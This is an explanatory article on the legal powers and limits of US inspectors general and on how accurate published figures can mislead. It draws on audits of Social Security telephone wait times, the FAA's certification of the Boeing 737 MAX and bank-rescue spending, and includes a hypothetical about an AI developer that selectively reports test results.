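# Inspectors General and the Selective Reporting of Measures by Agencies and Technology Developers

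## What is a statutory inspector general?

A statutory inspector general (IG) is an official whom a legislature places by law inside a public body to audit and investigate it, and to report to both its head and the legislature. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave the office its modern form in the United States. In July 2026, seventy IGs were at work across the federal government, each leading an office of inspector general (OIG) with its own staff. They look for waste and fraud. They also examine whether programmes work, which often means checking the figures an agency publishes about itself.

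A measure (also called a "metric" or "indicator") is a number that an organisation publishes to show performance or risk. Withdrawal happens when the organisation stops publishing or producing a measure. Redefinition happens when it keeps a measure's name but changes what it counts or how it counts it. Selective reporting is choosing which measures, definitions, periods or test runs to publish based on how the results look. An organisation can do any of these without publishing a false number, which makes them difficult for an official who usually checks whether numbers are accurate.

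### The 1978 Act and who holds the office

The federal government first introduced inspectors general (IGs) one department at a time. Congress gave the State Department an "Inspector General and Comptroller" in 1959, and the Kennedy administration created a similar post at the Department of Agriculture in 1962. In 1976, after congressional investigators had found widespread inefficiency in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in its internal audit units, Congress set up an IG there by statute. The House committee behind the change wanted a single official to oversee all audits and investigations, report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. The Senate committee that reported the general Act in 1978 argued that auditors have a conflict of interest if they work under the person whose programmes they audit. The Act originally covered 12 IGs. Amendments in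 1988, 2008, 2016 and 2022 added offices, widened access to records and tightened the rules on reporting and removal, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, a Congressional Research Service primer last updated in August 2026.

How an IG is appointed depends on the agency. The President nominates and the Senate confirms the 33 IGs of the cabinet departments and larger agencies. At 30 smaller bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, the agency's own head or board appoints the IG. Seven more IGs work under separate statutes, five of them in the legislative branch. The Congressional Research Service counts 35 IGs appointed by the President and 35 appointed by the head of the body they inspect. For presidential appointees, section 403 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, where the Act is now codified, requires a choice "without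 regard to political affiliation", based on integrity and proven ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. The President can also remove these IGs, but the law requires 30 days' written notice to Congress.

Section 403 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code places an IG under the "general supervision" of the agency head, or of the next officer down if the head delegates the task, and of no one else in the agency. Neither may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or completing an audit, or from issuing a subpoena. There are exceptions for national security, such as section 408, which lets the Secretary of Defense halt an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters.

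An IG also reports to Congress, and must keep both it and the agency head "fully and currently informed" of fraud and other serious problems. That phrase is in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-452* (1978), and section 404 of the U.S. Code repeats it almost word for word. The arrangement is deliberately uncomfortable. Constant quarrels with management make it hard for an IG to get anything fixed, but getting on too well with management defeats the purpose of the office.

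### Records, subpoenas and reports

An IG does not need a subpoena to get records from its own agency. Section 406 of the U.S. Code gives each IG timely access to all agency records that bear on the programmes in the IG's charge, and another law can narrow that right only if it expressly mentions inspectors general. This is the most important power in the Act for anyone interested in measures, because it lets auditors examine the call logs or case files behind a published average and see measures that the agency produces but does not publish.

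An IG's remedy for a refusal is weaker than its right to the records. If an official unreasonably withholds them, the IG reports the matter to the agency head, who may be the person who ordered the refusal. The refusal then becomes public through the IG's regular report to Congress, which must describe any attempt to resist oversight or delay access.

IGs use subpoenas to get documents, data and physical objects from companies and people outside the federal government, and a federal district court can enforce those subpoenas. An IG's staff may put a witness under oath, but the general power in section 406 does not let an IG force a witness to testify. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-799*, from 2018, accompanied a bill that would have let IGs subpoena testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees, after a panel of three other IGs had reviewed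 each subpoena.

What the IG learns then has to reach somebody. The Act provides several channels, at very different speeds.

The slowest route is the semiannual report. Under section 405 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, each IG reports to the agency head by 30 April on the half-year ending 31 March, and by 31 October on the half-year ending 30 September. The head has 30 days to send the report to Congress, with comments but without changes to the IG's text, and must make it public within another 60 days. If everyone takes the full time allowed, a problem that auditors find in April may not reach the public by this route until the end of the following January. It can take longer in practice. *Oversight diminished*, a report by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, found slower releases across departments in a period that overlapped the 43-day government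 shutdown of late 2025. It also noted that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a late report means that the OIG needed more time or that the agency's leadership delayed it.

An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them immediately to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven calendar days, along with any comments. This report is called a seven-day letter.

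An OIG must post an audit or inspection report on its own website within three days of giving the final version to the agency head, and the agency cannot block publication. Some material is withheld from the public, including classified information and details of an ongoing criminal investigation, but the Act gives no authority to withhold it from Congress. An IG who closes an audit without publishing it must describe that audit in the next semiannual report. This modest rule limits selective reporting by inspectors general, but the Act does not impose a similar rule on the agencies they inspect.

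Inspectors general (IGs) conduct audits, inspections and investigations. They use audits and inspections to judge programmes, while investigations concern individuals and can end in prosecution or dismissal. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference with the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose IG has examined patients' waiting times in all three ways. The IG audited the data across a regional network of hospitals, inspected one facility in Alaska, and investigated staff in North Carolina accused of manipulating the figures.

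### One audit from request to publication

An audit of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, followed the usual stages in 2025. In June the agency removed many measures of its telephone service from its public reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected, met the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, and announced on 23 July that he had agreed to an audit and to publishing a broader list of data, according to Nextgov's *SSA watchdog to audit agency's performance metrics* (2025). Two days later she wrote to the IG, asking whether waits had grown over the previous six months and how the agency collected its data on them, according to her office's *After Securing Commitment from Social Security Head, Warren Asks Agency Watchdog* (2025).

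The audit did not legally require Bisignano's consent, because an agency head cannot block an audit. His promise of full cooperation was still useful, because an IG can do little about a slow reply. The senator could not order the audit either. Statutes require some audits, but when a member of Congress requests one, the IG decides whether to do it. An IG can also start an audit on their own initiative.

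The office then set its own objectives. The two objectives of the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) were to determine whether the agency's telephone measures were accurate, and how much performance had changed during fiscal year 2025 and why. As worded, neither objective covers the agency's choice of which measures to publish, although the removal of measures had started the dispute.

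Fieldwork followed the Yellow Book, the government auditing standards that the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, sets for every IG audit. These standards require more evidence and fuller documentation than the standards for inspections.

Next came the draft. An OIG gives the agency's leadership a draft before release, so that officials can dispute facts and add context, and say whether they accept what the auditors propose. In this case Fox News reported from the draft before the public had the final version: the published figures were accurate, service had improved during the year, and the auditors had made no recommendations. The comment stage catches errors, and an auditor who skipped it would publish more of them. It also means that the agency knows the findings before anyone else and has time to prepare its own account of them. (A company or non-profit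 that a report names gets its turn afterwards, with 30 days from publication to send a response, which the OIG must attach, unless it had refused to help the auditors.)

An agency's failure to comment on a draft is now less well documented than it used to be. Section 405, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the semiannual report to list audits on which the agency sent no comment within 60 days. A December 2022 amendment, which the printed Code includes only in a note, replaces that part of the reporting requirements with a shorter list that omits this item.

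The SSA Office of the Inspector General released report 032517 on 22 December 2025, 150 days after the senator's letter. Michelle Anderson had signed it as "First Assistant", the title of the official who takes over when an IG's post is vacant. On the day of the report's release, the agency issued a press release titled *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) concluded from the same audit's data that the agency's headline measure, "average speed of answer", masked longer waits. The two accounts differ over what the measure counts.

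### What an inspector general cannot do

When an IG report recommends a correction, the OIG sends the report to the agency head, the relevant committees of Congress and whoever requested the work, and posts it online within three days. The agency head then has six months to decide on the findings and recommendations, and must complete any action the decision requires within 12 months of the report. If the agency misses the 12-month deadline, the IG lists the matter in every semiannual report until the agency has finished.

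The agency must reach a decision by these deadlines, but it may disagree with the inspector general. Under Section 405's definition of "final action", if management concludes that no action is necessary, that conclusion completes the process. The Social Security audit contained no recommendations, so the agency had no correction to carry out.

Under the 1978 Act, an IG cannot fine anyone, grant or revoke a licence, or order an agency to change a policy or restore a deleted table. 5 U.S.C. § 422 also bars an agency from transferring "program operating responsibilities" to its IG. The House committee reasoned in 1976 that an inspector who runs a programme ends up auditing their own decisions. The problem has returned in a new form because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, recent administrations of both parties have involved IGs in designing anti-fraud programmes that the same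 IGs may later have to criticise.

An IG who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must report it to the Attorney General, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Many OIGs employ agents who can carry firearms, make arrests and execute search warrants when investigating suspected crimes, but choosing a flattering measure is seldom a crime.

Health care is a partial exception. The IG of the Department of Health and Human Services can exclude people and entities from federal health programmes, a sanction that can ruin a hospital supplier. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, summarised the IG's work from October 2025 to March 2026 as 881 investigations, more than 1,100 criminal referrals and more than 1,200 exclusions. The power to exclude comes from health-care law, and other IGs do not have it simply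 because they are IGs.

### Regulators, auditors and other inspectors

Most confusion about the office comes from its neighbours, whose work overlaps with it.

| Office | Whose work it examines | Who receives the findings | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | One agency, and those who spend its money | Agency head, Congress, the public | Nothing directly; it recommends and refers |
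| Special inspector general | One programme, in whichever agencies run it | Congress, usually the public | Nothing directly; it recommends and refers |
| Regulator | Firms and people in a field | The firms, and courts on appeal | Rules, licences, orders, fines |
| Government Accountability Office | Federal programmes generally | Congress, the public | Nothing directly; it recommends |
| Commercial auditor | A client's accounts | The client and its investors | An opinion on the accounts |

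A regulator oversees organizations outside itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, polices companies that sell shares to the public, including those that mislead investors, while its IG audits the Commission. If the Commission publishes misleading figures about how quickly it handles cases against such companies, the matter falls to the IG.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does work much like an IG's, but it belongs to the legislature and covers federal programmes in general, while an IG normally covers one agency. *Fraud Watchdogs* (Shuppy and Moller 2025), a comparison for the think tank Third Way, calls it by its nickname, the "congressional watchdog". Its head, the Comptroller General, serves one 15-year term and cannot be reappointed, under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*; nearly all IGs serve without a fixed term. GAO also has its own procedure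 for obtaining records. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the U.S. Code's *31 USC 716* lets the Comptroller General make a written request that states the legal authority and the reason, and the agency head has 20 days to respond. An IG is closer to the files and usually knows the agency better, but GAO is further removed from the agency and its head has less to fear from the people under audit.

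GAO has its own IG, whom the Comptroller General appoints. The GAO Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, September 1, 2025 through March 31, 2026* (2026) records 18 closed investigations and a request for a guaranteed minimum budget. Under its duty to report interference, the office stated in an earlier edition, the *Fall Semiannual Report*, that GAO had not tried to resist the office's independence or delay its access to information.

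Special inspectors general exist because some programmes span several agencies. Congress creates each office for a particular purpose and lets it expire. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction could examine spending by any federal department on rebuilding that country, so it could audit the whole effort to train and equip the Afghan forces. The Pentagon's IG could examine only the military's share. Special IGs reported every quarter, with detailed statements of spending. None was operating in August 2026, as the offices for the 2008 bank rescue and for pandemic recovery had recently closed.

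The title "inspector general" alone reveals very little about an official's powers. The Army, Navy and Air Force have inspectors general established by statute, but their history is separate and their authority quite different, and the Congressional Research Service leaves them out of its count of 70. The House of Representatives has an inspector general under its own rules, without a statute. When a bill or proposal mentions an inspector general, a reader has to ask who appoints the official, which records the official can demand, and who may publish the findings.

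Commercial auditors have the least in common with this group, though IGs often hire them. An OIG may contract out an audit to a private firm if it ensures that the firm meets the Comptroller General's standards, and such firms commonly audit agencies' annual financial statements. In its ordinary business, the same firm is paid by the client it audits and gives an opinion on whether the client's accounts are fairly stated. That opinion generally doesn't cover a company's other published figures, such as how many users it has or how often its product fails.

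## Can an inspector general examine a private company?

An IG can see some of a private company's records, but only in the course of overseeing an agency, so it has to show how the company bears on that agency's work. It usually gets access by auditing the regulator that supervises the company, auditing the contracts and grants under which an agency pays the company, subpoenaing the company's documents, or investigating it for fraud. None of these lets an IG go through a company's files simply to find out which figures the company chose not to publish.

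### What each route opens

An audit of the regulator demands the least from the company. The IG has a right to the regulator's records, including anything the company has filed, such as applications, safety analyses and letters. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Department of Transportation Organization Manual, Office of Inspector General* (2023) describes this as a right to materials "available to the Department", which may not include an analysis the company never shared. The IG's recommendations also go to the regulator, which then decides how hard to press the company.

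When an agency pays a company, the agency's IG can check what the money bought, but how much the company has to show depends partly on the agreement it signed. The special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP), whose office Congress created to oversee the 2008 bank rescue, asked the Treasury early on to write oversight into its agreements. For the rescue of the car makers, the office wanted a clause giving it access to relevant documents and personnel. Access to personnel mattered because a subpoena would bring only documents. SIGTARP's *Initial Report to the United States Congress* (2009) records that the Treasury put such language into its recent contracts. According to SIGTARP (2010), however, the Treasury had left the language out of its agreements with the companies that collect mortgage payments, and said it would use it only where it thought this "appropriate".

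An IG can subpoena documents and data that a company has never given to any agency, even if the company has taken no public money. The IG's purpose limits this power, as two rulings by the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbouring states show. In 1993 the court refused to enforce an IG's subpoena against a railway because the IG was checking whether the company complied with the rules, which was the agency's job. In 1997 it upheld a subpoena against a ranching partnership because the IG was testing how well the agency ran a programme. An IG could therefore obtain the same company document in one inquiry but not in another.

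In *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead*, Edwards (2001) relied on both rulings in his opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. The Department of Transportation's IG had joined the trucking regulator in a project against companies that falsified safety records, including logs showing how long drivers had gone without rest. On 13 July 1998 the regulator sent an investigator to two companies that shared an address. They refused to cooperate and then refused to comply with the regulator's subpoena. The regulator had no power to search premises, but in October an agent of the IG obtained a warrant and seized the records the next day.

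The court ordered the government to return the companies' property. Edwards said the IG had "merely lent his search and seizure authority" to a routine enforcement case. The IG's position was hard to defend because, according to the project's planning document, the review would not focus on the regulator's operations. The trial judge, Thomas Hogan, had reached the same view of the IG's powers. Transport Topics' *Carriers Get Support in Ruling* reported his warning that an IG who does the regulator's enforcement work puts his independence and objectivity at risk.

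Congress had meanwhile changed the law for this one department. A 1999 statute lets the Transportation IG investigate allegations of fraud or other crime by anyone subject to the department's rules, "whether or not they are recipients of funds". The appeals court declined to decide how far this power extends because no case under the statute was before it. The department's manual describes the power more broadly, as authority to investigate any person or entity subject to the department's laws, and omits the reference to fraud and crime. Even read narrowly, the statute gives the IG unusually direct authority to investigate companies. But it requires an allegation of crime, and a company that publishes only its best figures has not necessarily committed a crime if those figures are accurate.

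### The Boeing 737 MAX audit

The Transportation IG's work on the Boeing 737 MAX shows how much an audit of a regulator can reveal about a company. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Investigators identified flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) as a contributor to both accidents. It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The Secretary of Transportation and several members of Congress asked the IG to review how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe.

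The office first published a timeline of events in June 2020, which made no recommendations but promised them in later reports (DOT OIG 2020). The main audit followed in February 2021. Its summary, DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, first reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The auditors attributed the failure to gaps in the FAA's knowledge that this process allowed. The agency had a "significant misunderstanding" of the software and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash.

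The FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), an account of the full audit. Boeing's safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. Neither omission required Boeing to submit a false number. Boeing had largely chosen what to emphasize in the documents the FAA reviewed, and nothing in them marked the software as a particular concern.

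Delegation made this worse. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees do certification work. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification of the aircraft to Boeing's engineers, including the flight controls that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Delegation is reasonable in that the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA has too few people to check everything. But it meant that the people judging the software's safety worked for the company that wanted to sell it. DOT OIG found that the scheme did not ensure that those employees were adequately independent, and that the FAA's engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing's staff. This also limits an IG who audits the regulator, because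 work that the regulator never looked at may have left no trace in its files.

A regulator can also obstruct an audit of itself. After spending twenty months following up whistleblowers' disclosures, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" the IG's review of the crashes. They also found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, which the FAA ran to decide whether the aircraft could fly again. The obstruction finding is tentative, but it points to a weakness of this route, since the IG depends for evidence on officials whose own conduct is under review.

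All 14 of the IG's recommendations concerned the FAA, which accepted every one. They covered its guidance on certification and its oversight of Boeing's delegated staff. One was to update the rule for changed versions of existing aircraft so that it dealt properly with new technology, a central issue in the MCAS case. Fierce Electronics reported that the FAA planned to complete one recommendation by the end of March 2021 and the other 13 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. The federal website that tracks IG reports still lists two as open, including the one on changed aircraft.

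The IG could not tell Boeing to do anything, because an IG's recommendations do not extend to private companies. However, an Act of Congress required a panel of experts to review delegated certification, and that panel did make recommendations to Boeing. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) counts 53 recommendations from the panel, of which 44 went to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both.

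DeFazio and Larsen, two House Democrats, were angry with Boeing but still had to frame their request to the IG as a complaint about the FAA. They asked the office to review the agency's "refusal to exercise proper oversight" of the company. Their example was a cockpit alert that did not work on more than 80% of 737 MAX aircraft. By their account, Boeing kept building aircraft with the fault and concealed it from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. An audit of the FAA's files during that time would therefore have found nothing about the alert.

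### The survey of rescued banks

The special inspector general for the bank rescue went directly to the companies. By June 2009 the Treasury had put about $330 billion into more than 600 institutions, nearly $200 billion of it through the Capital Purchase Program, which bought shares in banks. The banks did not have to keep the money in a separate account or report what they did with it. In December 2008, eight days after the office was created, the special inspector general recommended that the Treasury require such reports, but the Treasury did not agree. It did collect figures on lending, and by March 2009 it had extended its monthly lending survey to every bank in the program, as GAO had recommended.

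So on 5 February 2009 the special inspector general's office wrote directly to all 364 institutions that had completed funding agreements by the end of January, and every one replied. The office asked each institution whether it had kept the money separate, how it had used the money so far and what it planned to do with the rest. It also asked for supporting documents, such as internal emails and budgets, and for a signed statement that the answers were accurate.

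SIGTARP (2009) analysed the 360 replies from banks in the Capital Purchase Program, leaving out the insurer AIG and three recipients in the car industry. More than 98% of the banks described actual uses of the money. Of the six that did not, five had received it only in January and described their plans, and the sixth intended to give it back. Banks could name several uses:

| Reported use | Banks | Share of the 360 |
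|---|---|---|
| Lending | 300 | 83% |
| Capital cushion and other reserves | 156 | 43% |
| Investments | 110 | 31% |
| Repaying debt | 52 | 14% |
| Buying other banks | 15 | 4% |

The Treasury had chosen to measure the program by lending, so its monthly reports did not show that 52 banks had paid off debts or that 15 had bought competitors. The auditors wrote that collecting lending data "tells only a small part of the story". They collected the information the Treasury had decided not to collect, and did not need to accuse it of publishing anything inaccurate.

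The survey had serious limits, most of which the auditors stated. They did not check the answers independently. Most replies gave no dollar amount for new lending, and the auditors warned that the data would not support statistical inference. Banks also knew what the public wanted to hear, and a bank that had used its money in three ways could list the most popular one first and omit another. The percentages are also shares of banks, not of dollars. Of the 364 institutions surveyed, 283 had received less than $100 million each and together held about 2% of the money, while eight institutions held 73%. The 83% figure for lending is therefore weak evidence of where most of the dollars went.

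Treasury officials objected to the whole exercise because money is fungible. Nobody can say that a particular public dollar paid for a particular loan, they argued, and a bank might have made the same loan without any help. They were right about cause and effect, and the survey could not answer that point. The special inspector general replied that disclosure does not need that much precision. A family that pays all its income into one account cannot say which pay cheque covered which bill, but it can still explain what it did with a large year-end bonus. An auditor can also easily check some of the banks' claims, such as that a bank repaid a named loan or bought mortgage securities. The reply is a good argument for requiring reports, though the auditors did not carry out such checks in this survey.

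Despite the survey, the Treasury rejected the recommendation again in its comments on the draft, and in September it marked the recommendation "closed". That month Barofsky (2009), the special inspector general, complained to the Senate Banking Committee of the Treasury's "continued refusal" to accept it. His office issued a second audit on 10 December. SIGTARP reported that by the end of January 2010 the Treasury had reversed itself and would survey every recipient and publish the results bank by bank.

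The Treasury then created a regular measure on the same basis. The U.S. Treasury's *Supporting Statement and Request for Clearance* describes an annual survey of about 640 institutions, each needing an estimated 80 hours to answer. The Treasury would post every reply and name the banks that failed to send one. It also posted a summary of each bank's regulatory data, so that readers could compare a bank's account of itself with figures it had filed for another purpose. SIGTARP's *Use Of Funds Survey Responses* shows that the special inspector general's office had meanwhile posted the individual replies to its own survey online, after promising to remove only what the law required it to withhold.

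It is hard to say how much of the change the survey caused, because thirteen months passed between the recommendation and its adoption, and Congress and the press were asking the same question throughout. The survey did remove one objection, that the banks could not give useful answers. But every bank had taken public capital and was supervised by a federal banking regulator, and the office surveying them had an IG's investigative powers. The 100% reply rate is therefore a poor guide to how companies without such ties would respond.

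### A developer with no contract and no regulator

Suppose a company trains advanced AI models, sells nothing to the government and needs no licence to release a product. With each model it publishes a system card, which reports test results and known risks. It runs a dangerous-capability test ten times and publishes only the three results that look best. An IG who wanted to see the other seven would have few ways to obtain them.

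An IG would have no licensing file to audit and no contract with an access clause. The 1999 transport statute would not apply unless the company fell under transport rules, as it might if its software drove lorries. Other IGs can investigate fraud involving their own agency's programmes, but a selective report to the public is not addressed to any agency. If the developer had sent the same three results to an agency that asked for all ten, that agency's IG would have something to investigate.

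A subpoena is the only power that might still get an IG the missing results, and the IG would have to be investigating an agency's conduct. Suppose a federal department bought another firm's service, which ran on the developer's model, and officials relied on the system card when they approved the purchase. The department's IG could audit that decision and might subpoena the developer's full test records to see whether the officials had been misled. The developer could contest the subpoena in court, where the 1997 ruling would help the IG if the audit was really about how the department buys software. The 1993 ruling would help the developer if the IG seemed to be using the audit to check the developer's safety.

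| Record | Could an IG see it? |
|---|---|
| Results and letters the developer sent to an agency | Yes, if the agency's own IG is reviewing the agency's work |
| A contractor's records of using the model on government work | Yes, through the contract or a subpoena |
| Test results the developer never sent to anyone | Only by a subpoena tied to an agency's programme |
| What the developer's staff know | Only if they agree to talk |
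| The published system card | Yes, like any reader, with no power to check it |

An IG could also write to the developer to ask for information, as the special inspector general did with the banks. The developer would be free to ignore the letter or to send only some of what the IG asked for.

A licensing regulator would expand what an IG could examine, but only somewhat. The regulator's IG could read whatever the developer had filed with the agency and ask why officials had accepted three test results out of ten. Under the truckers' ruling, inspecting the developer would remain the regulator's job. If the regulator let the developer's own employees do most of the inspecting, the IG would face the same gap in the files as the auditors of the 737 MAX.

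## How can an accurate figure mislead?

The developer that published three of its ten test results would have reported accurate figures, but a reader who took them as typical of all ten would be misled. Rechecking the three would not reveal the problem. Withdrawal and redefinition are two of at least six ways an organisation can mislead with accurate figures. The examples in the table use an imaginary bus company that publishes the share of its buses that arrive on time.

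| Way | What the organisation does | What the bus company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Stops publishing or producing the measure | Takes the punctuality figure off its website |
| Redefinition | Keeps the measure's name but changes what it counts | Calls a bus on time if it is ten minutes late, when the limit used to be five |
| Excluded cases | Leaves out cases that would make the figure worse | Ignores the buses it cancelled |
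| Flattering denominator | Divides by a total that includes many easy cases | Adds night buses, which meet no traffic |
| Substitution | Offers an easier measure in place of the one people want | Reports how many buses leave the depot on time |
| Timing | Picks the period or starting point that looks best | Compares this month with the month of the snowstorms |

Any of these can have an honest reason. A company might drop a figure that nobody reads, or change a definition because the old one counted the wrong thing. The six also overlap, since leaving out hard cases and adding easy ones both improve an average. All six appear in the figures of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), most of them in what it published about its telephone service in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

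### What the agency removed

SSA's national telephone line received about 94 million calls that year. Callers could use an automated menu or ask for an employee. If the estimated wait for an employee was more than five minutes, the agency offered to call back and keep the caller's place in the queue. SSA could therefore publish how long people stayed on hold, how long they waited for a callback, or an average across both groups.

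The Social Security Administration (SSA) changed the measures on its public web page several times, and its Office of the Inspector General listed examples in an appendix to a December 2025 audit. For October 2024, the appendix lists one measure, "average speed of answer", which SSA describes as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. In March 2025, SSA added 13 more, including average waits on hold and for a callback. In April, it kept only three of those 13 but added charts and four live figures refreshed every two minutes. SSA had five commissioners or acting commissioners during the year, and its staff told the auditors that the page reflected what each leadership thought most important for the public.

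In the spring, readers could compare one measure with another. USA TODAY's *How long will you wait for Social Security help?* (2025) describes an Internet Archive copy of the page from 22 May. The page listed a live wait of 1 hour 46 minutes on hold and 1 hour 44 minutes for a callback, along with an average speed of answer of 20.3 minutes.

Frank Bisignano had become commissioner that month. On 6 June the agency replaced the page with a maintenance notice, and on 16 June it put up a shorter version. By USA TODAY's count, SSA had stopped publishing 34 measures. Kornfield and Natanson (2025), in *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics*, gave the same dates, using archive records that a coalition of unions compiled and the Washington Post checked. By 25 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who reposted the USA TODAY article on her Senate website, was complaining to Bisignano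 about the remaining figures.

The inspector general's appendix dates the removal a month later. Its June entry still lists the live figures, and its July entry records that SSA removed everything except the average speed of answer, the number and percentage of calls that automation handled, the total number of customers served, and the percentage of calls answered by time interval. The appendix gives only months, so the June entry may describe the page in the first week of June. That would reconcile the two accounts, but the auditors do not explain the dates.

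The shorter page had no historical trends. It listed the wait for online services as "0 minutes" and the average speed of answer as 19.2 minutes. The agency also removed processing times for retirement, disability and other benefits, although Kornfield and Natanson noted that another of its pages still had some historical claims data for download.

Withdrawing one measure left another in its place. The average speed of answer was an old measure, and there is no sign that SSA changed how it calculated it. A spokesperson told Axios (2025), in *Scoop*, that the figures Bisignano had shown Warren used a "long-held measurement methodology". But readers in May could see the 20-minute figure next to the figure of an hour and three-quarters, and in late June they could see only the 19-minute figure.

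The agency's spokespeople said the change was meant to reflect people's real experiences and point them to the fastest service. Bisignano was more direct at a congressional hearing on 25 June, saying that if the agency showed a wait of an hour and a half, "people are going to be discouraged and not call". He also said that three out of four callers used the callback, so they were not waiting on the phone. Judy Chu, a California Democrat, asked him to restore the measures, and he avoided the question until her time ran out.

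His reason deserves some weight. Someone who gives up after seeing a frightening number may go without money they are owed. But the wait was just as long after the agency hid the figure, and a caller who can see a live figure can choose a quieter hour. His argument is weakest for the monthly averages, which mattered mainly to Congress, journalists and advocates, yet SSA removed the monthly trend in callback waits from the page along with the live figures.

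Warren's staff tested the line with 50 calls between 12 and 20 June. More than half never reached a person, and the average wait was 102 minutes. The inspector general's data later showed a June average of 64.5 minutes for callers who stayed on hold, Nextgov reported. The staff's small test therefore overstated the usual wait on hold, but it was somewhat closer than the 19.2 minutes on the agency's page.

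### Working out the wait

The auditors recalculated SSA's monthly measures from the data in the agency's telephone system and concluded that the published figures "were accurate." Their report also shows why an accurate average was so far below what callers experienced.

SSA employees spoke to 33.1 million callers during the year, including 9.3 million who had stayed on hold and 23.8 million who had received a callback. In its average speed of answer, SSA counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, which brings the average down to 15 minutes. Callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov, and those who took a callback waited 108.6 minutes, according to the auditors. The 15-minute average is far below both figures because it includes millions of callers who accepted a callback but not the time they waited for it.

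To estimate how long callers waited to speak to an employee, the callback waits have to go back in:

(33.1 × 15 + 23.8 × 108.6) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 93 minutes

Callers spent about 497 million minutes on hold and about 2,585 million minutes waiting for a callback. The total averages 93 minutes per caller across 33.1 million callers, roughly six times the published average.

This is an approximation because the inputs are rounded and some callers waited on hold before accepting a later offer of a callback, so the two kinds of waiting overlap. Starting instead from Nextgov's 59 minutes for the 9.3 million callers who held gives 95 minutes, close enough to suggest that the method is sound.

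SSA has a fair point about callbacks, because a person waiting for one can do things, such as cook dinner, that are hard to do on hold. If the question is how long callers spend on hold, a callback involves little or no waiting. But the agency used the figure to answer a different question. In its December 2025 press release about the audit, SSA called the same measure the "average wait time", and Nextgov found that Bisignano and the agency used the two terms interchangeably.

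Even the 93 minutes leaves out about 25 million calls that ended without service, because SSA excludes them from its average waits. In about 3 million of these calls, the caller got a busy message. The agency classed most of the rest, 21.3 million calls, as "abandoned in queue". Many of these callers did give up, after average waits that ranged from 22 to 38 minutes over the year, but the label also covers callbacks that SSA cancelled because it had not made them by the end of the day. The auditors did not report how many callbacks were cancelled.

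Cancelling those callbacks also keeps the callers who would have waited longest out of the callback average, so the 108.6 minutes covers only the callbacks that SSA managed to make. Calls that ended in a busy message or in the abandoned category together make up roughly two in five of the calls in which somebody tried to reach an employee. This share counts calls rather than people, so someone who rang four times before getting through appears four times. The shorter page had also dropped the answer rate and the busy rate, the two measures that would have been most informative about these calls.

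### A real improvement, and where the agency measured it from

Service did improve during the year, on every measure of waiting in the audit:

| Average wait, in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| On hold, for callers who did not take a callback | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| For a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

The agency did make progress, which the auditors credited to a new telephone system and staff reassignments. Calls abandoned in the queue also fell, from 3.4 million in January to 911,000 in September.

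The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting month. SSA's press release compared January with September, when the average speed of answer was about three-quarters lower. January was the worst month of the year. The agency told the auditors that a new law affecting the benefits of more than 3.2 million people had increased calls that quarter. The fall from October to September was 45%.

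January was also four months before Bisignano took office. By the end of May, his first month, the average speed of answer had already fallen to 11.6 minutes, about four-fifths of the way from its January level to its September level. Current and former officials made a similar complaint about his August letter to Warren. They told GovExec that he had taken credit for improvements from the Biden years and blamed his predecessor for problems that did not exist (*In partisan letter, Bisignano shifts blame on 1-800 call times*, 2025).

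The clearest gain of his own tenure came in July, when SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line and the average dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. Those employees do no field office work on the days they answer phones. SSA's managers told the auditors that they had found no major problems in the offices so far, but the auditors did not check, so some of the waiting may have moved from the phone to the field offices.

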